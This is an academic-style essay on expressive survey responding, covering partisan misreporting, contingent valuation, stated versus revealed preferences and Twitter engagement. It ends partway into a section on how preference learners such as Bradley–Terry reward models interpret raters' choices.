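Suppose unemployment has fallen under a government that Joan's party opposes, and a survey asks her whether it has risen or fallen. Joan thinks of two friends who changed jobs easily, a café near her home that can't find staff, a television report about a factory closing, and her low opinion of the ministers in charge. She answers that unemployment has risen.

She may have thought of her friends and the café, concluded that unemployment had probably fallen, and said the opposite because she didn't want to give the government credit. Researchers call this misreporting, or partisan cheerleading.

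Or she may have made a congenial inference. Few people already have a view of the unemployment rate, so she formed one when asked, and her loyalty made the factory and the ministers come to mind first. She considered nothing else and sincerely concluded that unemployment had risen.

The difference matters when Joan has to act. If she misreported, she still believes that unemployment has fallen and can act on it, so only her survey answer is wrong. If she made a congenial inference, she may make it again whenever she judges the government's record, including when she votes. She would probably think harder before resigning from her job, and might then remember her friends. So congenial inference should harm decisions most when people make them as casually as they answer surveys, which may well include voting.

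Joan may also be guessing sincerely. If she remembers only which party is in power, and thinks that party usually manages the economy badly, "risen" is her best guess. *Expressive Survey Responding*, the sceptical review by Ariel Malka and Mark Adelman, does not count such guesses as expressive, because the respondent is trying to be right. So a researcher who makes partisan answers rarer still has to show that she removed expressive answers rather than sincere guesses.

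### How researchers try to catch it

The most popular technique is to pay some respondents, chosen at random, for correct answers. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna did this first, in 2004, with five questions about the economy at $1 each. They measured bias as the percentage of errors that suited the respondent's party minus the percentage that suited the other party. Payment cut bias from 12.9 to 8.1 points, a marginally significant drop. In 2008 they paid $2, and bias fell from 9.9 points to 3.8. One would expect expressive answers to be most common when the questions mentioned that George W. Bush was president, but payment made no difference to those questions.

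In 2012, John Bullock and colleagues also tested paying people a smaller sum for answering "don't know". Without any payment, Democrats and Republicans differed by 14.5% of the answer scale. Paying for correct answers reduced this to 5.8%, and also paying for "don't know" reduced it to 2.8%. Nearly half of the respondents took the smaller sum, even when it was only a fifth of the payment for a correct answer. Someone who cares only about the money should accept that offer only if she thinks her best guess has less than a one in five chance of being right. Many of the partisan answers therefore probably came from people who knew they didn't know the answer. Malka and Adelman reply that such people may have been guessing sincerely, in which case the money persuaded them to stop guessing, and their switch to "don't know" isn't evidence that they had been cheering for their party.

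Payment has other weaknesses. It rewards both honesty and careful thought, so a smaller gap could mean less misreporting, less congenial inference, or both. It also rewards people for looking the answer up, and if enough of them do, the gap will vanish whatever they believed before. People may also learn to give the answer they think the researcher believes. Khanna and Sood avoided the first problem by mentioning the money only after people had read the question and had a chance to form a view. This works for only one question per survey, because after that people expect to be paid.

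A cheaper technique is to ask people to be honest or accurate. In 2008, Prior and colleagues' request cut bias to 3.4 points, a reduction similar to that from paying $2, while a similar request by Bullock and colleagues had no effect. A request gives nobody a reason to cheat, and it doesn't hint at which answer the researcher prefers. But people can easily ignore it, so we learn little when it fails.

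Some respondents may be answering a different question from the one they were asked. A diner who had terrible food and excellent service might rate the service as terrible if nobody asks about the food. Researchers can test for this by letting people answer the other question too. Omer Yair and Gregory Huber showed people dating profiles and asked them to rate how attractive each person was. Democrats marked down Republicans and Trump supporters by almost one point on a seven-point scale. This bias halved when they could first say what they thought of the person's politics, or knew they could do so later. Republicans showed no such bias. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair found that people were less likely to call opinions they share "facts" once they could say whether they agreed with them.

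The extra question may change the meaning of the original one. "Attractive" can describe a face or a whole person. A respondent who has just rated someone's politics may think the next question is about the face, and her new answer would then be no more honest than her old one.

List experiments protect people who are reluctant to admit something. One group sees four statements and reports how many they agree with, without saying which. Another group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, and the difference between the two averages is the share of people who endorse it. Adam Berinsky used this method on the rumour that Barack Obama is a Muslim. Republicans agreed with an average of 2.02 statements on the short list and 2.40 on the long one, which implies that about 37% believed the rumour, while 44% endorsed it when asked directly. This seven-point gap may not be expressive, because Democrats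 showed a similar gap, with 12.6% endorsing the rumour directly and 4.2% on the list. Democrats had no obvious reason to enjoy saying this about Obama, so careless answers or chance may explain more of the difference than expression does.

The other statements in a list experiment can also make it fail. If they resemble the sensitive one, they may bring new considerations to mind, and if they are too different, people may guess the purpose. More fundamentally, the list hides an answer from the researcher, so it mainly removes outside pressure. If people answer to express something to themselves, as Graham and Huber's experiment suggested they often do, hiding the answer may not change much.

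The remaining two techniques give the clearest evidence that some people misreport. In January 2017, days after Donald Trump's inauguration, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed 651 Americans a photograph of the crowd there and one of the crowd at Obama's 2009 inauguration. The photographs were labelled only A and B, and Obama's crowd was plainly larger. When asked which picture showed more people, 15% of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters. It's hard to see how biased memory could explain this, since the photographs were on the screen. But the method only works if nobody could sincerely believe the wrong answer, and such questions are rare. In the same study, Schaffner and Luks asked other respondents which picture came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters got it wrong. Many of them may have believed Trump's claim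 that his crowd was bigger.

The other technique compares answers with official records, which exist for few of the things surveys ask about. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, Enrijeta Shino and colleagues asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizeable share of the Republicans whose records showed they usually voted by post said they voted in person. Some may have misremembered, although this is less likely for people who had voted the same way in several elections in a row.

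### Forty-four studies together

Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University who has worked on several of these techniques, obtained the raw data from 44 American studies and analysed them all in the same way. They cover about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. He coded each answer from 0, the most Democratic option available, to 1, the most Republican, and fitted the equation

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*R* + *β*₂*T* + *β*₃(*R* × *T*) + error

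where *R* is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats, and *T* is 1 for people who received a treatment meant to reduce expressive responding, such as a payment or a request. The gap between the parties without any treatment is *β*₁, and *β*₃ is the change in that gap when people receive the treatment.

Measured partisan bias averaged about 19% of the scale, and the treatments reduced it to about 14%, a drop of roughly a quarter. Of the 48 estimates, 39 pointed towards less bias, but only 20 were statistically significant. Payment reduced bias the most, by about a third. Requests and unasked questions each reduced it by about two points, and no list experiment in the collection found any expressive responding.

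Democrats and Republicans also tended to give high answers to the same questions, even though researchers had chosen most of the questions because they suspected partisan bias. Across the 242 questions, the correlation between the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it.

Graham then looked for the people who express themselves most, and found no clear evidence that they were strong partisans or educated people. Both explanations predict that they would be, because strong partisans have more loyalty to express and educated people are better at working out which answer suits their party. Treatment cut the gap by 17% among people who leaned towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong ones, but these differences could be due to chance. Educated people were, if anything, slightly less affected. The clearest difference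 was between white respondents, whose bias fell by nearly a third, and Black respondents, whose bias fell by less than a tenth, which neither explanation had predicted.

Schaffner and Luks found that the gap between Trump and Clinton voters on the crowd photographs grew with education, from 9 points among people without a college education to 25 among those with one. Malka and Adelman used that result, among others, to argue that expressive responders are mostly committed partisans who will act on their loyalties anyway. The pooled data don't support that generalisation. They don't fit a simple account of misreporting or of congenial inference either, and some of what the treatments removed may have been neither.

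The figure of a quarter may also be too low, because people determined to cheer for their side will do so even when asked not to, or too high where payment led people to look up answers. We also can't tell from it which topics attract expression. Evidence was strongest for subjects such as the economy, guns and immigration, and weakest for Covid-19, but 29 of the studies covered only one topic and very few used more than one kind of technique, so the differences between topics could come from differences in method.

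### Seventy per cent, or nothing

After Trump won the 2024 election, Democrats and Republicans quickly swapped their views of the economy. Two experiments used money to test whether they meant it. Both ran on the survey platform Prolific in spring 2025, but their results were very different.

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, asked roughly 1,000 Americans in September 2024, and about as many in March 2025, to forecast inflation over the following year. Some participants would receive a fixed $4 a year later. Others would receive up to $10, depending on how accurate their forecast was. The table gives their forecasts, in per cent.

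| | Mean, fixed pay | Mean, accuracy pay | Median, fixed pay | Median, accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **September 2024** | | | | |
| Democrats | 2.14 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Republicans | 7.26 | 2.37 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Independents | 8.44 | 3.41 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| **March 2025** | | | | |
| Democrats | 14.90 | 6.32 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Republicans | −1.59 | −0.55 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Independents | 4.40 | 5.48 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

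Rholes and Wabitsch report that supporters of each party who were paid a fixed amount forecast higher inflation when the other party held the presidency. Paying people for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties by about 70%, and they conclude that most partisan disagreement about inflation is cheap talk.

The 70% figure depends on measuring the gap by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the Democrats' forecasts to make their distribution match the Republicans'. This distance fell by 75% in September and 66% in March. On this measure, one Democrat who changes her forecast from 60% to 4% can close as much of the gap as 28 Democrats who each change theirs from 6% to 4%. The gap between the two parties' median forecasts fell by less than 40% in March, from 3.2 points with fixed pay to 2.0 points with accuracy pay.

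Some of the wild forecasts were probably careless. Independents have less reason to cheer for a party, yet paying for accuracy cut their average forecast from 8.4% to 3.4% in September. But carelessness can't easily explain why paying for accuracy made the largest difference to Republicans and independents in September and to Democrats in March, after their party had lost power. Rholes and Wabitsch take this as evidence of partisanship, and they are probably right. But partisanship could have led people to reason hastily toward answers they liked, as well as to exaggerate deliberately. People who stood to earn $10 also had a reason to find a published forecast and copy it. The 70% is better read as the share of the gap that disappears when people have a reason to be careful than as the share that people were making up.

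Graham ran the other experiment in April and May 2025, with more than 2,500 people. He asked them to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet released, and offered some of them $2 for the correct number (Dolan, 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). Without the bonus, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive about the economy than Democrats. With it, they were 0.38 more positive. The difference between the two gaps was well within the range of chance.

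Graham also found that people who could win the bonus spent longer on the questions than those who could not, and were more likely to leave the page, apparently to look things up. But when he had people write down their thoughts before answering, the two groups reasoned in much the same way. People offered the bonus still disagreed despite trying harder, which is evidence against congenial inference as well as misreporting. He does not rule out a small effect, and a typical effect would have been small, since a cut of a quarter would have brought the gap to 0.33.

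The two experiments ran within weeks of each other on the same platform, so the political moment and the kind of participant probably don't explain the disagreement, but the payments might. Under Graham's rule, a wrong forecast of 50% inflation earns the same as a wrong forecast of 5%. Pay that depends on closeness gives people a reason to abandon wild answers in particular, and those answers dominate Rholes and Wabitsch's measure.

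A $2 bonus may also be too small. Suppose Joan thinks her honest guess has a 30% chance of winning it and her loyal guess has a 20% chance. The loyal guess then costs her an average of 10% of $2, or 20 cents, and she may well think that's worth it. But larger payments haven't reliably had larger effects, which counts against this explanation. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found a partisan gap of 32% of the scale on contested questions such as immigrant crime and voter fraud. The gap fell to 23% when they paid 25 cents for a correct answer, and to 26% when they paid a dollar.

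How much of an answer is expressive also depends on the question. In April 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked the same people to predict how many Covid-19 cases the US would confirm that month and what share of the public would approve of Trump's handling of the pandemic. Paying for accuracy roughly halved the partisan gap in predictions of approval, but had no significant effect on the gap in predictions of cases, which if anything grew. The sample and the payment were the same for both questions, so no single percentage will describe how expressive people are in surveys.

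### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think even a quarter is misleading, because expressive answers seem to be rarest where people worry about them most. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, studied two rumours, that Obama is a Muslim and that the Bush administration was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Besides running the list experiment, he asked people to set aside their feelings about politicians, and told them that others sometimes endorse such rumours just to say something bad about someone. Neither made a significant difference to how many people endorsed the rumours.

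Berinsky also tried making expression tedious. He told one group that endorsing the rumour would bring five more minutes of questions, and another that rejecting it would. Among Republicans asked about Obama, 44.4% endorsed the rumour when neither answer added questions, 41.6% when endorsing did and 47.7% when rejecting did. The 3.3-point rise when endorsing was quicker suggests that a few people choose whichever answer finishes the survey sooner, and that they account for the whole 2.8-point fall when endorsing was slower. The same comparison for Democrats and the September 11 rumour left 3.5% who might have been expressing themselves. Berinsky concludes that expressive responding is very limited. But his groups were so small that even a nine-point fall among the Democrats wasn't statistically significant, so this test could have missed a moderate amount of it.

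Many commentators hoped that Republicans who endorsed the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election didn't mean it. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, tested this with requests for honesty, a list experiment, and chances to express related feelings. Paying for the "correct" answer wouldn't have worked, since a believer would see it as a payment for repeating what the researcher thinks, so they let people bet on predictions about the future based on the claim. They found minimal expressive responding on all of these tests. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, about half of them confidently.

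Malka and Adelman point out in *Expressive Survey Responding* that the early payment studies mostly asked about topics that were not very contentious, such as spending on debt service, where partisan gaps were already small. Payment removed about half of those gaps, but only about a third of the larger ones that Peterson and Iyengar found on contested topics, and it did not significantly change the gaps on Covid-19. People's behaviour during the pandemic was consistent with their answers. Phone location data showed that people in Republican counties did less social distancing than people in Democratic ones, even after Allcott and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the counties.

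Malka and Adelman also doubt that an answer given for money is the sincere one. In Bullock and colleagues' data, people's unpaid answers to factual questions predicted their votes better than their paid answers did. Malka and Adelman argue that a partisan who admits to her friends that the other side has a point faces their disapproval, while in a private survey she can admit it for a few dollars without that consequence. On their view, this makes the paid answer the less sincere one. The argument has some merit as an account of what drives votes, but it doesn't show what people believe. Graham objects that someone who doesn't believe a claim shouldn't count as a believer just because she acts like one.

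Spending is limited evidence of whether people mean what they tell surveys about the economy. Chicago Booth's *Trump supporters say they're optimistic. They're not spending* reports research by Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Nasim Khoshkhou, who found that supporters of the winning side in five presidential elections became more optimistic about the economy without changing how much they spent. Rholes and Wabitsch cite other economists who found that partisan sentiment does affect spending. Even if Mian and colleagues are right, their result doesn't prove that the optimists were pretending. In *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, Wang, Koh and Monninger (2026) find much the same split in people's expectations as the daily Gallup polls showed, with clear partisan swings about the national economy and small or negligible ones about their own finances. Someone who sincerely expects the country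 to do better but her own income to stay the same has no reason to spend more.

The sceptics are persuasive about rumours, stolen elections and Covid-19, where several different methods found little or no misreporting. A broader claim that people hardly ever misreport would be less persuasive, because the crowd photographs and the Florida voting records are hard to explain unless some people did. Most partisan answers to factual questions are probably sincere, but a minority are not, and the size of that minority depends heavily on the question.

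### Questions without correct answers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts. Researchers can pay Joan for giving the right unemployment rate because the government publishes it. They can ask her which of two crowds is larger because one of them is, and they can look up how she voted. If they ask her whether unemployment matters more than inflation, or whether a chatbot should ever refuse to answer a question about politics, they have no correct answer to reward and no record to check. If they paid her for the "right" value, they would only learn whether she can guess what they value.

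Requests for honesty, list experiments and unasked questions can be used on questions that have no correct answer, but they have also found the least evidence of expressive responding. In one list experiment about values, however, conservatives endorsed progressive taxation more often when nobody could see which statements they had agreed with. Since a list mainly removes outside pressure, this may be preference falsification, with conservatives hiding a view that their friends would dislike.

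Bullock and colleagues speculated that people who misstate facts for their party may misstate their attitudes as well. Malka and Adelman found no convincing evidence that they do, at least on the issues that divide the parties, but hardly anyone has had a good way to test this. Expression may be more common in answers about attitudes than in answers about facts, because no statistic can disprove a loyal answer about values, which makes it even easier to give. It may also be less common, because a person who says what her party says about taxation could be reporting her values accurately if she values loyalty to the party. Graham's estimate of a quarter is for questions on which Joan can be wrong, and nobody has a comparable figure for other questions.

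## Are choices a better guide to values than statements?

Nobody can pay Joan for the right answer about what she values, but a researcher could watch what she does instead of asking her. Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what their choices imply they want, given assumptions about how they choose. Many economists trust only revealed preferences, because buying something costs money and saying you want it doesn't. Environmental economists have argued for decades about whether to trust stated preferences, since some of the things they have to value are never for sale.

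Suppose a tanker spills oil along a coast and a court has to decide how much the company owes. Economists can work out part of the loss from behaviour, such as how far people used to travel to reach the beach. But someone may care about the seabirds without ever going to see them, and her behaviour won't show it. Economists try to measure this kind of concern with contingent valuation, which the OECD defines as asking people directly what they would pay for a hypothetical change in something that has no market. American courts have accepted such figures as a measure of environmental damage. The method was fiercely disputed after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, and Exxon funded some of its critics.

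### Paying to feel good

One of the critics' main pieces of evidence was a telephone survey of people around Vancouver. In *Valuing public goods*, Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) asked one group what they would pay for a long list of environmental services, including wildlife protection, clean water, waste disposal and preparation for natural disasters. The average answer was $136. A second group, asked only about disaster preparation, gave an average of $152. A third group, asked only about extra rescue equipment and staff, which were one part of disaster preparation, gave an average of $123. The groups' median answers did not differ significantly, so people seemed willing to pay as much for a small part of the programme as for all of it.

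The first group also divided up the money they had offered. On average, they put $29 towards disaster preparation, including $14 for rescue equipment and staff. Rescue equipment and staff were therefore worth $123 or $14, depending on what else people had heard about first.

Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that people were buying moral satisfaction. Supporting a good cause can make someone feel generous whether the cause is large or small, so a respondent who wants that feeling has no reason to offer more for the larger one. In terms of the earlier formula for voting, her answer would mostly measure *E*, the value of the act, rather than *G*, the value of the result.

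Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, argues that economists have confused two meanings of "warm glow". The economist James Andreoni used the term for the benefit donors get from giving away their own money. Survey respondents don't give anything away, and many critics of contingent valuation seem to have meant the pleasure respondents get from declaring support for a cause for free. Bishop asks why the first group stopped at $29 for disaster preparation if they could have had more good feelings for free. That objection is weakened by the fact that they were dividing a sum they had already named. But Bishop also points out that similar inconsistencies occur when no good cause is involved, which is harder for Kahneman and Knetsch to explain.

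### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known example comes from a 1992 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues. They told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked what they would pay for nets to prevent it. Some people read that 2,000 birds died each year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88. The first group offered 4 cents a bird, and the last offered less than a twentieth of a cent.

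Economists call this insensitivity to scope. It is hard to explain if the answers measure how much people want birds to survive. Someone who wants that should be willing to pay more to save a hundred times as many, unless she can't afford to or stops caring after the first 2,000. The sums are so small that most people could probably afford more. If people generally stopped caring after the first few thousand birds or the first few lakes, polluters could satisfy the public by cleaning up a few lakes and leaving the rest dirty.

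Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, think that the respondent pictures a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. The picture upsets her, and she converts the strength of that feeling into dollars. She would picture much the same bird if she had read a different number, so the number hardly affects her answer. They write a response as

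*X* = *A* + *S* + *e*

where *A* is the person's feeling about the thing, *S* is whatever is specific to the kind of answer she has to give, and *e* is error. If *A* matters most, people should rank issues in much the same order whatever scale they use.

In an earlier study, Kahneman and Ritov tested this on 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum, using 37 public problems, such as the threat of pollution to the peregrine falcon. Each visitor used only one scale: dollars, political support, importance, or the satisfaction they would expect from contributing. The ranking by dollars correlated at 0.84 with the ranking by support, 0.76 with importance and 0.84 with satisfaction. The scales were only reliable enough to give correlations of 0.85 to 0.90, so the dollar answers added little to a simple rating. Similarly, when people set punitive damages in 28 imaginary lawsuits, a task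 that did not involve buying anything, cases that made people angrier generally drew larger awards.

People notice quantities when a researcher makes them prominent. Kahneman and Ritov asked people about a series of species whose numbers had fallen by different amounts, and people offered more money when the fall was larger. But a larger fall added about the same sum whether the species was popular or obscure. Anyone who values each dolphin more than each toad should pay more to save an extra thousand dolphins than an extra thousand toads.

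### Expressing a feeling without meaning to

None of this shows that people answered in order to express something. Hamlin and Jennings' man with the hammer expresses pain without wanting to, and a respondent may express her distress about the birds in the same way. She may be trying to say what saving them is worth, with only her feelings to guide her. In that case her answer is outcome-directed but a poor measure of the outcome's value.

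The evidence fits this explanation better than it fits moral satisfaction. If people ignored quantity because they wanted to feel generous, they should pay more attention to quantity when they only rate how important a problem is. Baron (1997) notes in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that these ratings are also insensitive to quantity. Drivers also offered only about 20% more for a safety device that cut their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000, even though protecting oneself is not especially generous.

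Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, tried to stop respondents from thinking of their answers as donations. They said that the programme's size was fixed and that it would go ahead only if more than half of the respondents would pay their share. This did not make respondents more sensitive to quantity. Across 11 experiments, the results generally counted against warm glow as the explanation. Baron and Greene think people judge how important a kind of good is and give too little attention to how much of it they would get.

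Experiments with real purchases support the same conclusion. Bishop describes two, one with restaurant vouchers and the other with orange juice, stationery and a camera. In both, how much people would pay for an item depended on whether it came alone or as part of a larger bundle. In the second experiment, the inconsistency disappeared when the goods would go to charity, which is the opposite of what we would expect if moral satisfaction were the cause.

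Defenders of contingent valuation add that people in many surveys do offer more for larger goods, and that when they don't, there can be a good reason. People in northern Wisconsin would pay more to increase the local wolf population to 300 than to 800, because they worried about their pets, their livestock and the deer. Richard Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys* argues that critics use the word "embedding" for several different effects, some of which economic theory predicts. But a survey can pass a test of scope even if its offers reflect quantity poorly. In a drinking water study that Carson himself described, a 600-fold increase in risk raised people's offers only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

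Insensitivity to scope is therefore good evidence that an answer doesn't measure a quantity, but only weak evidence that the respondent was being expressive. Someone who sincerely wants to save birds and someone who wants to be a person who saves birds could both offer $80 however many birds it would save.

### Promises and payments

People who enjoy making generous offers will probably promise more than they pay. To test this, researchers ask some people what they would pay for something and have the same people, or others like them, actually pay for it. They then divide the average promise by the average payment. A ratio above 1 indicates hypothetical bias.

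John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 such studies in 2001 and found less bias for private goods than for public ones. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, applied stricter criteria, using only studies that elicited the promise and the payment in the same way. This left 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio of promise to payment was 2.60, in line with List and Gallet's data, but the median was only 1.35. A few huge overstatements, the largest 25-fold, pulled up the mean. People also exaggerated more when they promised more. The simplest version of the paper's model predicts almost no bias for a promise of $10 and a twofold overstatement for one of $32.50.

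Later figures are similar. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, collected 462 comparisons from 87 studies. The ratio of what people said they would pay to what they paid had a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41, so in a typical comparison people promise about 40% more than they pay. The claim that surveys inflate values two or three times is true of the average but not of most comparisons.

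Expressive answers may explain some of this excess. *Self-image and valuation of moral goods* presents a model in which people enjoy thinking well of themselves, and uses it to explain why hypothetical bias is sometimes very large and sometimes absent. If this is right, the bias should be larger for public goods, because people presumably feel better about promising to save a lake than about promising to buy strawberries. The evidence for this is mixed. List and Gallet found a larger bias for public goods. Murphy and colleagues confirmed the result when they rechecked List and Gallet's data, but their own data supported it in only some versions of their model. Atozou and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. Some of the exaggeration probably has a more ordinary cause, such as people forgetting their other bills.

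### When people think the answer counts

Defenders of surveys think many of these comparisons are unfair, because the respondents knew their answers would change nothing. In 2007, Richard Carson and Theodore Groves set out conditions under which people should answer truthfully. The most important is consequentiality, the respondent's belief that her answer may affect what happens. She also has to believe she will pay if the programme goes ahead, and the question should be a yes-or-no choice on one proposal at a stated price.

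Suppose a researcher asks whether she would vote for nets over the oil ponds if they added $80 to her taxes. Let *v* be what the nets are worth to her, and *p* the chance that her answer decides the matter. Answering yes instead of no gains her

*p* × (*v* − $80)

For any *p* above zero, this is positive if the nets are worth more than $80 to her and negative if they are worth less. She should therefore tell the truth even if *p* is one in a million. If *p* is zero, her answer makes no difference, and economic theory can't predict it.

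Voluntary pledges are different, even when people believe that they count. Someone who wants the nets may pledge more than she will pay, in order to get the programme started, and then leave others to pay for it. The form of payment may also change what people think the question is about. In *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a model based on moral norms explained people's stated willingness to pay for environmental quality, except when the researchers framed the payments as taxes.

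Bishop cites several studies in which hypothetical bias disappeared once the questions met conditions like Carson and Groves'. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that consequentiality was one of several techniques that significantly reduced it. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 when researchers used some technique to reduce bias and 1.58 when they didn't. However, most of those researchers used other techniques, such as warning people that respondents tend to exaggerate, and only 17 comparisons involved an explicit question about consequentiality.

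Carson and Groves' argument also leaves out *E*, which can outweigh a small expected cost here just as it can in a large election. If the nets are worth $50 to the respondent but would cost her $80, and her answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the matter, saying yes costs her only 0.3 cents on average. Bishop argues that good feelings can't explain answers to consequential questions because those feelings are no longer free, but they may still cost very little.

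If *p* falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, nobody should change her answer according to Carson and Groves, but some people should switch to the answer they enjoy giving according to the low-cost theory. If bias disappears even in surveys where each person has a tiny influence, then either *E* is very small or people don't make this calculation. The second seems likely, since a person who believes that a question is real may take it seriously without estimating her influence. In that case, researchers can reduce expressive answers even in large surveys, where each respondent has little power.

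### What a payment doesn't show

People express themselves by paying as well as by promising, though paying makes an endorsement more expensive. Everyone who calculates these ratios still treats the payment as the true value and the promise as the error. Bishop's version of Andreoni's model shows how to separate self-expression from other motives for paying, at least in principle.

Suppose a woman gives $50 to protect grizzly bears. If she couldn't give, the most she would pay to have a stranger give $50 in her place is the value she puts on the extra protection. Now suppose instead that when she gives her $50, a stranger who had planned to give $50 keeps the money. The bears gain nothing from her gift, so the most she would pay for the chance to make it is the value of her warm glow. If she enjoys giving because of what it means, perhaps that she is someone who looks after wild animals,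 the warm glow is also expressive in Hamlin and Jennings' sense. The charity sees only the $50, so it can't tell how much of it she gave for the bears.

Her actual donation can also be smaller than the value she puts on the result. If she expects other people to save the bears anyway, she may give nothing, however much she cares about them. A higher figure from a survey would then be closer to the truth, although an economist would record the difference as hypothetical bias.

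Choices also depend on what people can afford, what they are used to and what they notice. A tenant who lives beside a motorway may hate the noise but have no money to move. A man may have used the same bank for 30 years without comparing it with another. Someone who inferred their values from these choices alone would conclude that the tenant prefers to live there and that the man prefers his bank to others.

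In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen began to press a more basic objection, that an observer can't infer a preference from a choice without assuming something about the person's motive. In an example he published in 1993, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Judging only by her choices, an observer would conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. Her choices seem contradictory unless the observer knows that it is rude to take the last apple.

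Even this explanation doesn't settle her motive. She may care about the outcome and want somebody else to have the apple. She may be following a rule, or she may like being the sort of guest who leaves the last one. Sen used "commitment" to mean acting on a principle even when it makes one worse off, and pointed out that economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses have no way to describe it. If they say she preferred to leave the apple, they are only repeating what she did.

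### Clicks and answers on Twitter

Social media companies have relied on revealed preferences on a large scale. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted whether a user would retweet a post, reply to it, linger on it or engage with it in other ways, and ranked posts by those predictions. If engagement were a reliable sign of what people want, users should have been glad to see the posts the algorithm chose.

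Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including how it made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The comparison matters since a person's feed may be angry simply because she follows angry people.

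The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their opponents. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower than the recent political ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with tweets in chronological order, so it held their attention even though it showed them political tweets they said they wanted less.

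This is a strong reason not to assume that behaviour shows people's real values. A driver who slows down to look at a crash doesn't want more crashes, and a user who lingers on an infuriating tweet may not want more of those either. Some engagement is also expressive. Someone who retweets an insult about the other party may be cheering for her side, but the algorithm would respond by showing her more insults.

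Milli and colleagues then built each person a feed of the ten tweets they said they most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and made people happier. But they were less partisan almost entirely because they had fewer tweets by the other side, and less hostile almost entirely because they had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

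These users may really have wanted to hear less from their opponents, or some may have answered "no" to an opponent's tweet in order to boo it and would have missed such tweets had they disappeared. We can't tell which from the survey. It also doesn't show what would happen if a company ranked millions of tweets this way. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of the 20 tweets, so users may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without such hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more from their own side.

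### Two separate distinctions

Stated and revealed preferences are different kinds of evidence about what a person values, but neither kind shows by itself why the person acted. People can make both statements and choices either to express who they are or to bring about an outcome.

| | Outcome-directed | Expressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated** | A resident tells a council survey that she would pay more tax for flood defences, because she expects the council to act on the results. | A man says he would pay $80 to save drowning birds, because he likes to think of himself as someone who would. |
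| **Revealed** | A family pays more for a house away from a main road, because they want to sleep. | A woman gives $50 to protect bears, and would give it just as gladly if another donor then kept back $50. |

A researcher who replaces a survey with sales records is studying choices instead of statements, but she still doesn't know whether people are trying to bring something about or to express who they are. To find out, she has to change something that matters for only one of those motives, such as whether a donation for bears actually helps them. Some evidence is hard to classify even as a statement or a choice. A rater who picks one of two chatbot answers makes a choice, but she doesn't have to live with it, which makes it more like a survey answer than a purchase in that respect. Some behaviour has neither motive. A user who lingers on an infuriating tweet may not be trying to bring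 about or express anything, but an algorithm that learns from her attention will still show her more tweets like it.

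## What does a preference learner infer from an expressive answer?

When a rater compares two chatbot answers, the record usually shows little more than which one she picked. It doesn't capture her reasons, as Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. Preference learning fits a model of what people want to such records, so the algorithm's designer has to assume something about how wants lead to choices. The standard assumption doesn't account for a rater choosing an answer to express who she is.

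### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a reward, which is a single number. The chance that a rater picks answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on answer 1's lead, which is its reward minus the reward of answer 2:

chance of picking answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−*lead*))

This is the logistic function, which turns a lead of −4 into a chance of 2%, a lead of 0 into 50%, a lead of 1 into 73% and a lead of 4 into 98%.

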